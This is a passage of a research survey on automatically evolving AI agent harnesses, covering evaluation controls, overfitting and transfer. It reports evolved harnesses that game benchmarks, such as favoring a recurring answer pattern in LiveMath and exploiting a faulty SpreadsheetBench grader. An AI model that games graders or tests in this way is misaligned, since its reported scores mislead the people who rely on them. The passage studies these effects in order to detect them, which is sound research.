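A reasonable objection to matching budgets this way is that harness evolution runs its search only once. The search here uses 5 × 89 = 445 attempts, and each later task then needs a single attempt. Parallel sampling needs five attempts and a checker for every task. Even a two-point gain on new tasks could soon make the evolved harness the better choice. The comparison on the search tasks therefore matters less than whether the gain holds on new ones.

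A study that claims a better harness has to rule out extra computation as the cause of its gains. In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) raised a Salesforce agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 75.5% to 83.2%, searching and reporting on the same 89 tasks. They argue that computation does not explain the gain, because the evolved agent used about four times as many tokens on six newly solved tasks but hardly more on those the original could already solve. However, an agent that simply retries until it succeeds would also spend its extra tokens on the hard tasks. The model also ran at its default reasoning effort for the original agent's published score but at high effort for the evolved agent's. Giving the original agent the same effort and number of tokens would show whether extra computation explains the gain.

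### The evolved harness on new tasks

Wang and colleagues also divided Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 search tasks, 10 validation tasks for choosing the best version, and 34 test tasks. On the test tasks, the evolved harness gained 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, gained nothing with GPT-5.4 and lost 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average was 63.2% before and after. With ten rounds instead of five, the harness lost 0.3 points with Opus.

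This is good evidence against large gains but weak evidence against small ones. One task in 34 is worth about three points, and each result averages only two runs. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, found that the score of an unchanged harness typically has a standard deviation of about four points on 53 Terminal-Bench tasks. In a test with 34 tasks, two runs and three models, that implies a standard error of roughly three points for the average gain, so a true gain of five points could have gone unnoticed.

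Wang's group also did not test the full published AHE method. They switched off its "explore agent", which looks for harnesses already tuned to the benchmark, so that any gain had to come from the feedback. That was sensible for their question, but it makes the result weaker evidence of what a user of the complete method would get.

Zeng and colleagues ran a larger test with the official versions of AHE and Meta-Harness, starting from mini-SWE-agent. They ran the evolution eight times for each model and tested every resulting harness eight times on 53 held-out tasks. AHE raised GPT-5.6 Terra from 64.7% to 69.5%, but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna from 56.0% to 55.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 71.0% to 66.9%. The average change is again almost zero. With this many runs, though, the gain for Terra is about three standard errors and the loss for DeepSeek about two, so the edits probably helped Terra and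 hurt DeepSeek. Meta-Harness gained 1.8 points with Terra and lost 1.4 with DeepSeek. The searches used only 18 training tasks, and a larger set might have given better results.

AHE did better on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet-editing tasks. Its score on held-out tasks rose 7.6 points with DeepSeek and 8.8 with Luna, but fell 3.6 with the weaker GPT-5.4 nano. So the flat result on Terminal-Bench does not apply to harness evolution in general.

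### Picking the luckiest version

Repetition can also inflate a score when the loop chooses among harnesses. Suppose ten harnesses are equally good, and each measured score has a standard deviation of four points. The highest score will average about six points above the true value. A loop that keeps the top scorer will show a gain even though none of the edits helped.

Zeng and colleagues measured this effect in two methods that evolve written instructions, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite. Scores on the validation tasks rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the search. When they ran every version eight more times on the same tasks, the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points. Because the tasks were the same, overfitting cannot explain the difference, and the original gains were mostly due to chance.

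Some of the proposals were good, however. The group had a model write 100 sets of instructions and tested each many times on ten new tasks. Choosing the best set for each task raised the success rate by over three points more than chance would if all the sets were equally good. But the usual selection methods could not find the good ones. With one run of each of two candidates, selection by test results picked the better one 49.7% of the time, and a language model judge did no better. On this evidence, more careful testing might improve harness evolution more than a better proposer would.

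In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) reached a similar conclusion with small harnesses for competition math. They compared ADAS and a newer evolutionary system, ShinkaEvolve, with a program that sampled designs at random and kept the best. All three picked harnesses that scored more than ten points lower on the test questions than on the validation questions. Asking the model each question several times and taking the most common answer lost only about five points and beat all three on the test. When they evaluated the chosen harnesses ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve and random sampling were indistinguishable.

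Other studies show the same pattern. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the final test score was below the best validation score in 115 of 162 runs. *EMHO* (2026), which evolves harnesses for agents that navigate and handle objects, reports that in several runs, later edits raised or maintained the search score while the held-out score stalled or fell. Its final harnesses still beat the initial one on held-out tasks.

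### Edits that fit the benchmark

Some edits record the answer to a particular problem. In the harness scaling runs of Wang and colleagues, one edit specified which version of the Coq proof software to install for a particular build task. Another added facts about a specific dataset to the prompt so that the agent would count its tokens correctly. Such edits help the agent pass one task but don't help it with others.

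Held-out tasks expose edits of this kind, but they miss edits that exploit a pattern found throughout a benchmark. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of advanced mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result was provable. That option was the right answer every time. Three methods of harness evolution produced harnesses that told the agent to favor it. The test questions had the same pattern, so the shortcut worked there too. With one evolved harness, the agent correctly answered all 53 test questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

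To measure such effects, Ding and colleagues compare the seed harness *H*₀ and the evolved harness *H* with two altered versions. They give the seed as much computation per task as the evolved harness uses, for instance through repeated attempts, and call it *H*₀⁺. They also remove the shortcuts they can find from the evolved harness, which gives *H*⁻. If *S* is the score, the total gain splits into three parts:

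- Overfitting: *S*(*H*) − *S*(*H*⁻)
- Test-time scaling: *S*(*H*₀⁺) − *S*(*H*₀)
- Remainder: *S*(*H*⁻) − *S*(*H*₀⁺)

An agent searches for the shortcuts and a person reviews its findings. The agent may miss some, so the overfitting figure is a minimum, and real improvement could account for at most the remainder.

In one run on SWE-bench Verified, a small Qwen model's score rose by 27.1 points. The evolved harness warned the agent whenever a patch added 12 or more lines, a threshold taken from the search tasks, where most successful fixes were short. Removing such rules eliminated 23% of the gain. The harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the seed, and giving the seed a similar amount of computation recovered another 23%. The remaining 54% came from changes that would be useful almost anywhere, such as telling the agent when an edit had failed to modify the file.

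Across 21 combinations of model, method and benchmark with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and test-time scaling for 14%. These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Thirteen of the 21 cases come from the two benchmarks where shortcuts were most obvious, LiveMath and ALFWorld (a text game about household chores). In the five SWE-bench cases, overfitting explains only about 5% of the gain on average, and about 90% is explained by neither overfitting nor test-time scaling. But two of those five harnesses scored worse than the seed on held-out tasks, even though the audit had found no shortcuts in them, so the unexplained gain can include a good deal of luck or undetected overfitting.

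ALFWorld also shows that the term "overfitting" can be hard to apply. For a very small model, Meta-Harness produced a 503-line program that encoded where objects are usually found and how to heat, cool or clean them. The program never called the model. It won every game used in the search and 93.3% of the held-out games, including task types the search had not covered. Ding and colleagues suspect that the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, had already learned the game during training. The program does play ALFWorld better, but it would be useless for anything else.

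An evolved harness can also exploit a faulty grader. The grader that one research group released for SpreadsheetBench treated every formula as an empty cell. Zeng and colleagues found that, under this grader, evolved instructions raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 33.5% to 64.6%. Adding one sentence that told the agent to write values instead of formulas raised it to 62.5%. With a corrected grader, the evolved instructions raised the score only from 58.0% to 64.7%. Across all the benchmarks with repaired grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. These tests covered evolved prompts and skills (files of instructions that an agent can load), so they are weaker evidence about methods that rewrite a harness's code.

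DarwinX provides the best evidence that the harness itself can improve. Zhang and colleagues evolved a browser harness on 300 synthetic tasks and tested it on 1,260 separate tasks in ten web applications, with a different kind of grader. The score rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, not counting successes in which the agent broke the rules. Neither luck nor memorized answers can explain a gain of that size. But they started with a coding agent they had adapted for browsing, and Browser Use, an existing browser harness, scored 86.1% with the same model. Most of the gain therefore came from bringing a poorly suited harness up to the level of an ordinary one.

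### Adapting a harness to a single game

Wang and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a harness to improve, because strong models solve most of it with only a shell. So they also tried games with unfamiliar rules and constant feedback. This time they started with well-engineered harnesses and compared sequential refinement with harness scaling, which edits the harness for one task at a time.

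ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score rewards efficiency. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent earns (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15, so taking twice as many actions as a person earns only a quarter of the credit. The group used VISTA, a harness designed for these games, and allowed up to 2,000 actions in each of 25 games:

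| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VISTA with its memory switched off) | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Opus did better in 19 games and worse in four with full access to the harness than with the fixed harness. Terra did better in 18 and worse in six. The largest benefits came from tools. In one game, the player has to match symbols that may appear rotated or reflected. With only a memory file, Terra misread the symbols and was still stuck on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When allowed to write tools, it wrote a short program that read the exact pixels and compared the symbols in every orientation, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions.

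The budgets were equal only in game actions. Thinking and running tools did not count toward the budget, and the agents ran their own tools an average of 132 times per game with Opus and 197 times with Terra. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra computation, although that would not easily explain the result in the symbol game.

The second test avoids this problem by limiting time. In five games from EdgeBench, including NetHack and a theme-park simulator, the agent writes a program that plays the game and can repeatedly submit it for a score. Each run lasted 12 hours, including time spent editing the harness. The starting harnesses were Claude Code for Opus 4.8 and Codex for GPT-5.4. Harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Scores improved in seven of the ten pairings of model and game, but each figure averages only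 two runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

These results show that even a production harness can leave room for improvement on an unfamiliar task. The group never tried a harness from one game on another, so the results don't show that the agents built a better reusable harness. Many of the tools would clearly not work in other games. In the symbol game, Terra wrote 17 of them, roughly one for each level layout, with names like "level2_status". The practice of letting an agent build tools while it works might still be useful on other tasks, and Xia and colleagues had already tried it on software tasks with Live-SWE-agent.

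### Controls that separate the explanations

A study needs equal budgets to rule out repeated attempts as the cause of an improvement. The seed harness should get as many attempts as the search used, and as much computation per task as the evolved harness uses. Counting attempts usually measures the search budget accurately enough, because editing costs little compared with running the agent. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, analyzing the runs and writing the edits cost $256, while running the agent cost $3,667. Comparisons between methods should also use equal budgets. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) compares methods whose budgets differ by up to a factor of 24, although the method with the smallest budget usually did best.

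Held-out tasks guard against memorized answers. Ideally, some of them come from different benchmarks, because the LiveMath shortcut worked equally well on that benchmark's test questions. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) holds back tasks from the five benchmarks used in the search and also tests on five others.

Researchers also need to repeat the whole evolution, because two runs of the same method can produce harnesses of different quality. If σ is the standard deviation from testing one harness repeatedly, and τ is the standard deviation in true quality between evolution runs, Zeng and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of Δ between two methods requires about

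*N* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + σ²) / Δ²

runs of each method. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In nine papers on agent evolution, the typical lead over the strongest competitor was 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, detecting a lead of that size takes about 23 runs per method. If the researchers test each evolved harness many times, σ shrinks and about three runs are enough. Hardly anyone has done this. Of the 178 results that the group collected from those papers, only six averaged several evolution runs, and none came with an error estimate. Even without any evolution, a single run is imprecise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers happened to use.

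Finally, researchers should run both harnesses on the same tasks and compare the results task by task. Only tasks that one harness solves and the other fails help show which is better. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), an evolved harness scored 65.7% on ALFWorld and the original 64.2%, but they differed on only four games, three in favor of the evolved harness and one against. DarwinX solved 28 of 41 held-out terminal tasks, and its unevolved version solved 25. Even if DarwinX solved all of the original 25, two equally good harnesses that differed on three tasks would split them three to zero, in one direction or the other, a quarter of the time. With more tasks, researchers can compute an interval for the difference in scores by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks, with replacement, and recalculating the difference each time. If the interval includes zero,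 the study has not shown that the harness improved.

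## What the edits repair and where they still work

Some gains remain under the controls described above. An edit that prevents one kind of mistake helps only where agents make that mistake, so whether these gains carry over to a new language, benchmark or model depends on what the edits changed. In the most detailed study of this question, *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Siqi Yang and colleagues ran one method of harness evolution on eight programming languages with three models, read the resulting harnesses, and moved some of them between languages.

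### Eight languages and three models

The tasks come from Multi-SWE-Bench, which resembles SWE-bench but covers several programming languages. For each language, the group used 20 search tasks and set aside 50 held-out tasks. Each model edited its own harness for three rounds, starting from the minimal seed described earlier. The group also ran mini-SWE-agent, with the same limits of 80 steps and $1.50 per attempt. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved with the seed, with mini-SWE-agent and with the evolved harness, in that order:

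| Language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 12.9 / 61.9 / 87.1 | 34.3 / 60.0 / 65.7 | 22.9 / 27.6 / 27.1 |
| Java | 2.9 / 51.4 / 82.9 | 24.3 / 35.7 / 54.3 | 22.9 / 16.2 / 28.6 |
| C | 30.0 / 75.0 / 81.7 | 38.3 / 65.0 / 65.0 | 28.3 / 46.7 / 36.7 |
| JavaScript | 31.5 / 68.5 / 75.9 | 38.9 / 46.3 / 59.3 | 33.3 / 37.0 / 31.5 |
| TypeScript | 34.6 / 65.4 / 86.5 | 44.2 / 65.4 / 63.5 | 46.2 / 36.5 / 44.2 |
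| Rust | 11.1 / 31.5 / 72.2 | 18.5 / 44.4 / 35.2 | 24.1 / 31.5 / 20.4 |
| Go | 13.0 / 25.9 / 37.0 | 18.5 / 27.8 / 33.3 | 22.2 / 27.8 / 22.2 |
| Python | 75.0 / 72.6 / 73.2 | 73.2 / 71.4 / 66.1 | 67.9 / 65.5 / 67.9 |

Outside Python, the evolved harness beat the seed by an average of 55 points with Haiku and 23 with DeepSeek. It beat mini-SWE-agent by 21 and 5 points, so mini-SWE-agent's hundred or so human-written lines already provided most of the improvement over the seed. No model improved in Python, and GPT-5-mini showed no statistically significant change in any language.

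The pattern across the table is more reliable than any single result, because the group ran the evolution only once for each combination of language and model, and luck could account for a good part of any one score. The samples also seem smaller than planned. Three attempts at each of 50 tasks cannot produce scores of 12.9% or 87.1%, but 9 and 61 successes in 70 attempts would.

### Mistakes that a rule can prevent

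Yang and colleagues attribute most of the gains to what they call recoverable execution defects. A failure counts as one if the agent would plausibly have succeeded by acting differently at a step it could already perform, and if someone could have written down the right behavior as a rule in advance. They give three main examples:

- The agent edits a test file. The benchmark grades a patch by applying its own test changes on top of it. If both change the same file, they conflict, no test runs, and even a correct fix scores zero.
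- The agent submits code that does not compile.
- The agent submits its patch without running the test that the patch is supposed to fix.

The run with Haiku and C++ shows how the method repairs these defects. The seed solved 10% of the search tasks, and in 16 of the 18 failures the agent had edited test files, often alongside a correct fix. In the first round, the proposer added a rule against touching test files, and the score rose to 62.5%. In the second, it added a hook that checks for signs that the agent is about to submit. If the recent messages show no test run, the hook reminds the agent to build the project and run the failing test. The score rose to 72.5%. The third round didn't improve the score, so the method kept the version from the second round.

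Across all languages and models, the evolved harnesses solved 256 held-out tasks more often than the seed did. The agent using the seed had edited a test file on 81% of these tasks and had broken the test build in some other way on another 7%.

These figures make the gains easier to explain but also less relevant outside the benchmark. Editing a test file makes a patch fail only because of how the benchmark grades patches. Many people who use Claude Code or Codex want a new test with every fix, and the evolved rule would prevent that. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain reflects the grading procedure. The held-out tasks could not expose the problem because they are graded the same way. The advice to compile the code and run the tests is useful almost anywhere, but it seems to account for much less of the improvement.

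The same explanation covers the two parts of the table where the edits made little difference. In Python, the agents made mistakes that the researchers' software could detect in only 5.6% of cases. This figure is somewhat too low, because the check for broken builds cannot detect anything in a language without a compile step. GPT-5-mini also seldom made these mistakes, and it never wrote itself a rule about test files in the languages where the other models put that rule first. Yet it was the weakest of the three models with mini-SWE-agent, mostly because it failed to find the faulty code or to write a correct fix, and no general rule helps with that. A low score alone therefore does not show that a better harness would help, so someone has to look at why the agent fails.

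Yang and colleagues identified both flat regions after seeing the results, so the explanation is not an independent prediction. But it fits the wider pattern across the 24 combinations, where the rate of detected mistakes with the seed correlates strongly with the gain (*r* = 0.81).

The group also tested whether the method could learn something that is not already common advice. They deliberately made the obvious test command fail with an error message that included the fix. The grader had the same problem, so the agent could succeed only by applying the fix. The evolved harness never recorded the fix; the proposer wrote its usual advice about verification instead, and held-out scores fell slightly, within the noise. This is discouraging for production use, where much of what an agent needs to learn about a project is local facts of this kind.

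Different tasks lead to different repairs. *BOXBOX* (2026), a study of harness evolution for long performance-optimization tasks, describes five edits. One steers the next experiment toward a particular bottleneck, and another requires alternating measurements of the old and new versions when a gain is close to the noise. The other three change the harness's behavior directly, making it wait longer for slow commands so that the model uses fewer turns checking on them, compact the conversation after a certain number of messages, and recover a shell session that has exited. Claude Code already compacts long conversations and tolerates slow commands, so at least two of the five edits would probably add little there.

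### Moving a harness to another language

The harnesses for different languages contain similar advice but different commands. Yang and colleagues measured the overlap between two harnesses as the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items in the two combined. With Haiku, the average overlap across pairs of languages was 0.55 for general ideas, such as keeping a patch small, and 0.12 for concrete details, such as build commands and file patterns. The C++ harness includes advice to build with *make* and test with *ctest*. The Go harness includes advice to use *go build* and a warning that a new file will be missing from the patch unless the agent first stages it in Git.

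To see what the general advice is worth by itself, the group condensed the lessons from all the languages into ten guidelines that name no commands or file paths. They then measured how much of each language's gain these guidelines preserved with DeepSeek. If *m* is the score with the seed, *n* the score with the harness evolved for that language, and *u* the score with the harness under test, retention is

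ρ = (*u* − *m*) / (*n* − *m*).

In TypeScript, the seed solved 44.2% of the tasks, the native harness 63.5%, and a harness with the ten guidelines 53.5%. The guidelines therefore kept about half of the native harness's gain over the seed, a retention of (53.5 − 44.2) / (63.5 − 44.2) = 0.48. Their retention was 0.65 in C++, 0.68 in Java, and slightly above 1 in Go and JavaScript, where the specific commands apparently added nothing.

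The group also moved complete harnesses without changes between C++, Java, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Retention was positive in 18 of the 20 ordered pairs and averaged 0.63. In six pairs, the harness from the other language did at least as well as the target language's own. So most of the gain usually survived a change of language. But the model and the benchmark's grader stayed the same, and a rule against editing test files is equally valuable in all five languages.

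Some of these figures are shaky because they depend on a single native harness. In TypeScript, the harnesses from C++, Java and Go had retentions of 1.50, 1.40 and 1.30. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harnesses evolved on compiled languages already contained the advice that TypeScript needs. But the one evolution run for TypeScript may have produced a mediocre harness, since mini-SWE-agent also scored higher than it did. Every TypeScript retention figure is divided by that harness's gain, which was 19.2 points with a standard error of 8.8.

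The worst result came from moving the JavaScript harness to TypeScript, where retention was −2.30. A negative value means that the harness did worse than the seed, and this one implies a score of about zero. The same harness had a retention of 1.32 in C++. Yang and colleagues explain the difference this way:

1. JavaScript has no compile step, so its harness recommends running the failing test but says nothing about checking that the code compiles.
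2. In C++ and Java, running a test builds the project first, so the agent checks compilation without being told to.
3. TypeScript test runners often remove the type annotations without checking them. A patch with type errors can therefore pass its tests.
4. The grader does check types, and rejects the patch.

This could well explain some of the failures, but not a score of zero, because the seed doesn't mention type checking either and it solved 44.2% of the same tasks. Something in the JavaScript harness must have made the agent worse, unless the run had a technical fault. Anyone who moves a harness to a new setting should therefore compare it with the bare seed there, even if the two settings look closely related.

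### From Terminal-Bench to other benchmarks and models

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AHE, the method that gained nothing on average in the held-out tests by Yike Wang's group. AHE stores seven kinds of harness component in separate files. One agent condenses the traces into reports, which the proposer uses to choose its edits. For each edit, it must predict which tasks will improve and which might get worse. In the next round, AHE compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that did not work.

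Ten rounds of AHE with GPT-5.4 took about 32 hours and raised pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex. The comparison is biased toward AHE because its score is the best of the ten rounds and was measured on the same 89 tasks that guided the edits. Codex still scored slightly higher on the 30 hardest tasks, 56.7% to 53.3%. The bash-only seed was already within about two points of Codex overall, so a minimal harness and a production one performed similarly on this benchmark.

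The group then froze the evolved harness and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 75.6% of the tasks and the seed solved 75.2%, a difference of two tasks out of 500, so the accuracy gain had essentially disappeared. Some of the efficiency gain remained, as the evolved harness used 12% fewer tokens than the seed.

The frozen harness transferred better to other models. On Terminal-Bench 2, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen-3.6-Plus from 56.2% to 62.5%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%. These gains across models are larger than those of DGM's Polyglot harness. They are evidence that the edits were not tailored to GPT-5.4, but because the tests reuse the 89 tasks from the search, they don't show whether the edits were tailored to the benchmark.

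Models also differ in how well they suit the harness's limits, and a harness can lose much of its advantage even when the user changes only the model's reasoning setting. Lin and colleagues caution that evolution had fitted the step and time limits to GPT-5.4 at its "high" setting, where the harness gained 7.3 points. At the medium and extra-high settings, it gained only 2.3. Extra reasoning takes time, so more attempts ran into the time limit and counted as failures.

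To find out which edits mattered, the group added one type of evolved component at a time to the seed:

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Seed with evolved memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| Seed with evolved tools | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| Seed with evolved middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| Seed with evolved system prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| Full evolved harness | 77.0% | 53.3% |

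The memory file contains 12 lessons, such as leaving a performance margin and handling canceled jobs. The evolved tool is a 1,364-line shell that also shows relevant hints from nearby files. The middleware, code that runs between the agent's steps, forces a final check before the agent finishes. The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. On the hard tasks, memory alone scored ten points higher than the full harness.

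Lin and colleagues think that several components were pushing the agent to verify its work, so it spent its limited time on redundant checks. That seems plausible, but differences of a few points on 89 tasks could easily be chance, and ten points on the hard tasks are only three tasks. If they are right, adding an evolved rule to a production harness that already includes instructions to test could cause the same problem.

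Tools do not always help. When Yang and colleagues gave their method a ready-made tool for finding duplicated code, Haiku's held-out score fell from 11.1% to 9.3% during evolution. Without the tool, it rose to 22.2%. The traces suggest that the tool took up steps and attention that the agent needed for more useful habits.

AHE's predictions also show that a proposer can understand little about the side effects of its edits. The proposer correctly predicted about half of the tasks that improved from one round to the next, roughly five times as many as random guessing would. It predicted only 11% of the tasks that got worse, about twice the random rate. Rerunning the old tests is therefore a much more reliable way to catch regressions than rereading an edit's rationale.

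### Keeping benchmark-specific edits out

Two later methods are designed to produce edits that work more widely. *HarnessCompass* rejects any edit that names a specific task, test or code base. Advice must go into the prompt or memory, and any added code must do something concrete, such as running a test. In each round, the method develops code edits and advice separately, then merges the compatible ones.

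On the 450 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 solved 51.6% with the seed harness and 60.4% with the evolved one, a gain of 8.8 points that is too large to be sampling noise alone. AHE, starting from the same seed, reached 54.7%. Without further evolution, the new harness also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.6% on these tasks, a gain of about 15 tasks, even though both the tasks and the model differed from those used to evolve it.

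The intermediate versions show why held-out tasks are necessary. With only the ban on task-specific edits, the harness scored 62.0% on the search tasks and 58.4% on the held-out ones. The researchers then asked the agent where the harness had hindered it, and gave the proposer the complaints that the traces supported. The search score rose to 66.0%, but the held-out score fell to 55.8%. Developing the two kinds of edit separately raised the held-out score to 60.4% and left the search score at 66.0%. The last two harnesses therefore had the same search score but differed by 4.6 points on the held-out tasks.

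HarnessCompass probably showed larger gains because it ran the model without extended reasoning. In the AHE experiments, the same model with reasoning solved 75.2% of SWE-bench Verified using a similar bash-only seed, far more than HarnessCompass's evolved harness achieved without reasoning. AHE's own harness added only 0.4 points to that score. Some of the HarnessCompass edits may therefore make up for planning and checking that the model would do by itself with reasoning enabled.

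Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ModularRSI*, avoid benchmark tasks altogether during the search. They built 2,000 new tasks from public sources such as GitHub and Kaggle, and used 120 terminal tasks for one evolution run and 120 software engineering tasks for another. Starting from Terminus 2, the method separately evolves five parts of the harness: the main loop, tool use, the handling of tool output, the handling of the conversation history, and the decision that a task is complete. A final round combines them. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three attempts per task:

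| Search tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None (Terminus 2) | 47.6% | 73.4% |
| Terminal tasks | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Software engineering tasks | 49.4% | 76.4% |

Evolving the harness on either set of tasks raised scores on both benchmarks, with larger gains when the tasks resembled the benchmark. The harness evolved on terminal tasks also raised two other models' Terminal-Bench scores, GLM-5.2's from 59.6% to 61.8% and MiniMax-2.5's from 41.6% to 44.9%. Based on the run-to-run variation that Zeng and colleagues measured, the difference between two Terminal-Bench scores here has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. The 4.9-point gain is therefore probably real, while the gains of two or three points are individually uncertain, although scores rose in every case.

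Wu and colleagues also ran AHE and Meta-Harness on their Terminal-Bench tasks with the same budget. AHE reached 49.8% and Meta-Harness 49.4%, gains of about two points. When they let their own method edit the whole harness freely, the score fell to 46.4%, slightly below where it started. Editing all five parts together gave 44.2%. Like HarnessCompass, their method did better when it edited parts separately, presumably because this made it easier to tell which change had caused which result.

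Under these stricter conditions, scores on new tasks typically rise by roughly two to nine points, compared with 50 points or more for Haiku in several languages. Much of the difference comes from the starting points. Terminus 2 already manages long conversations, and HarnessCompass's gain was not measured from a starting score of 3%.

### Four distances from three tasks

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, started from a production harness, Claude Code. They used it to run the model LongCat-2.0 on tasks from AutoLab, where an agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve a working but deliberately weak program or model. The score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the result with the starting version and an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4.8 studied the agent's behavior on three system optimization tasks and edited the harness for four rounds. It could add instructions, a few standing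 rules and some hooks.

The group then tested the frozen harness at increasing distances from those three tasks:

| Tested on | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The three search tasks | +0.12 |
| Other system optimization tasks, same model | +0.06 |
| System optimization tasks with GPT-5.5 | +0.03 |
| Other kinds of tasks | No clear gain |

Half of the gain disappeared on new tasks of the same kind, and half of what remained disappeared with a different model. For comparison, Li and colleagues found that moving GPT-5.5 from Claude Code to its native harness, Codex, raised its average score by 0.019. A gain of 0.03 is therefore not trivial for a harness change, but it is small enough that it could be due to chance.

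The edits sound general. They tell the agent to work out what the grader rewards, save its best verified version, and restore that version before finishing. After every five commits, a hook prompts the agent to check whether progress has stalled and, if so, to consider a larger change. In one task, the agent responded by rewriting its Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. Such advice should in principle help with other long optimization tasks, so it is surprising that the gain vanished. Li and colleagues think that three tasks of one kind were too narrow a basis for the edits. Even a generally worded edit can address a problem that is common only in the tasks that prompted it.

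### Writing good edits and benefiting from them

When a gain disappears after a switch to another model, the edits may be bad, or the new model may be unable to use them. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by independently varying the proposer, the model that writes the edits, and the solver, the model that does the tasks. They used seven models and three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of external tools; and SkillsBench, which covers procedures from many fields. The proposers mostly wrote skills, which the solver has to load before using them. The researchers scored each task before the proposer saw its trace, so an edit could only help with later tasks.

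The choice of proposer made little difference. Averaged over three solvers, the best and worst proposers were never more than 3.1 points apart on any benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, by far the smallest proposer, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced 2.3. In one data-stream processing task, the agent kept failing because it left out a filter. Both models wrote skills with essentially the same steps, and either skill fixed the problem.

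Yang and colleagues found the same in a smaller test. The seed harness scored 18.5% in Go with DeepSeek as the solver. The evolved harness scored 34.2% with GPT-OSS-20B as the proposer, 33.3% with DeepSeek and 35.6% with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many of the useful edits are simple rules, such as "do not edit test files", that a small model can write as well as a large one.

This evidence has limits. Two of the three solvers in the comparison by Lin, Wu and colleagues were Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which gained less than three points on SWE-bench Verified even with the best of three proposers, so a better proposer had little room to stand out. The proposers were also writing text, which is easier than rewriting a harness's code, and GPT-3.5 was clearly too weak to rewrite code in STOP. Li and colleagues also found that which model writes a lesson can matter. Lessons that GLM-5.2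 drew from its own work improved its later scores but did not help the weaker LongCat-2.0, and GLM-5.2 gained nothing from LongCat's lessons.

Solvers differed much more. The table shows each model's score before evolution and its largest gain from any of three proposers:

| Solver | SkillsBench | MCP-Atlas | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.6% (+5.8) | 61.0% (+3.6) | 74.2% (+2.6) |
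| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.4% (+3.5) | 54.0% (+3.2) | 73.2% (+2.8) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.8% (+15.1) | 42.4% (+3.6) | 66.0% (+2.4) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% (+7.0) | 28.0% (+7.0) | 26.2% (+15.8) |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.7% (+1.1) | 25.0% (+4.3) | 20.7% (+19.3) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% (+5.8) | 3.6% (+1.0) | 3.6% (+4.4) |

Each of these figures is the largest of three gains, so they are all slightly exaggerated. Still, on each benchmark the largest gain went to a mid-strength model in the group. Lin, Wu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain less because they already solve many of the tasks. This is plausible for SWE-bench Verified but hardly for SkillsBench, where Opus initially solved only a quarter of the tasks and gained much less than Haiku.

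The weakest models had plenty of room to improve but often failed to use the edits. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus. Sometimes it named the right skill but put the request inside a larger action, so the harness did not recognize the request. Even after loading a skill, it followed the instructions in only 14% of cases, compared with 76% for Opus. A model judge rated its adherence at 0.52 out of 1 just after loading and 0.13 by the end, while Opus fell only from 0.89 to 0.80. In one case, Qwen3-32B treated a skill as a finished script, ran it once, and gave up when it failed, although the skill listed alternatives.

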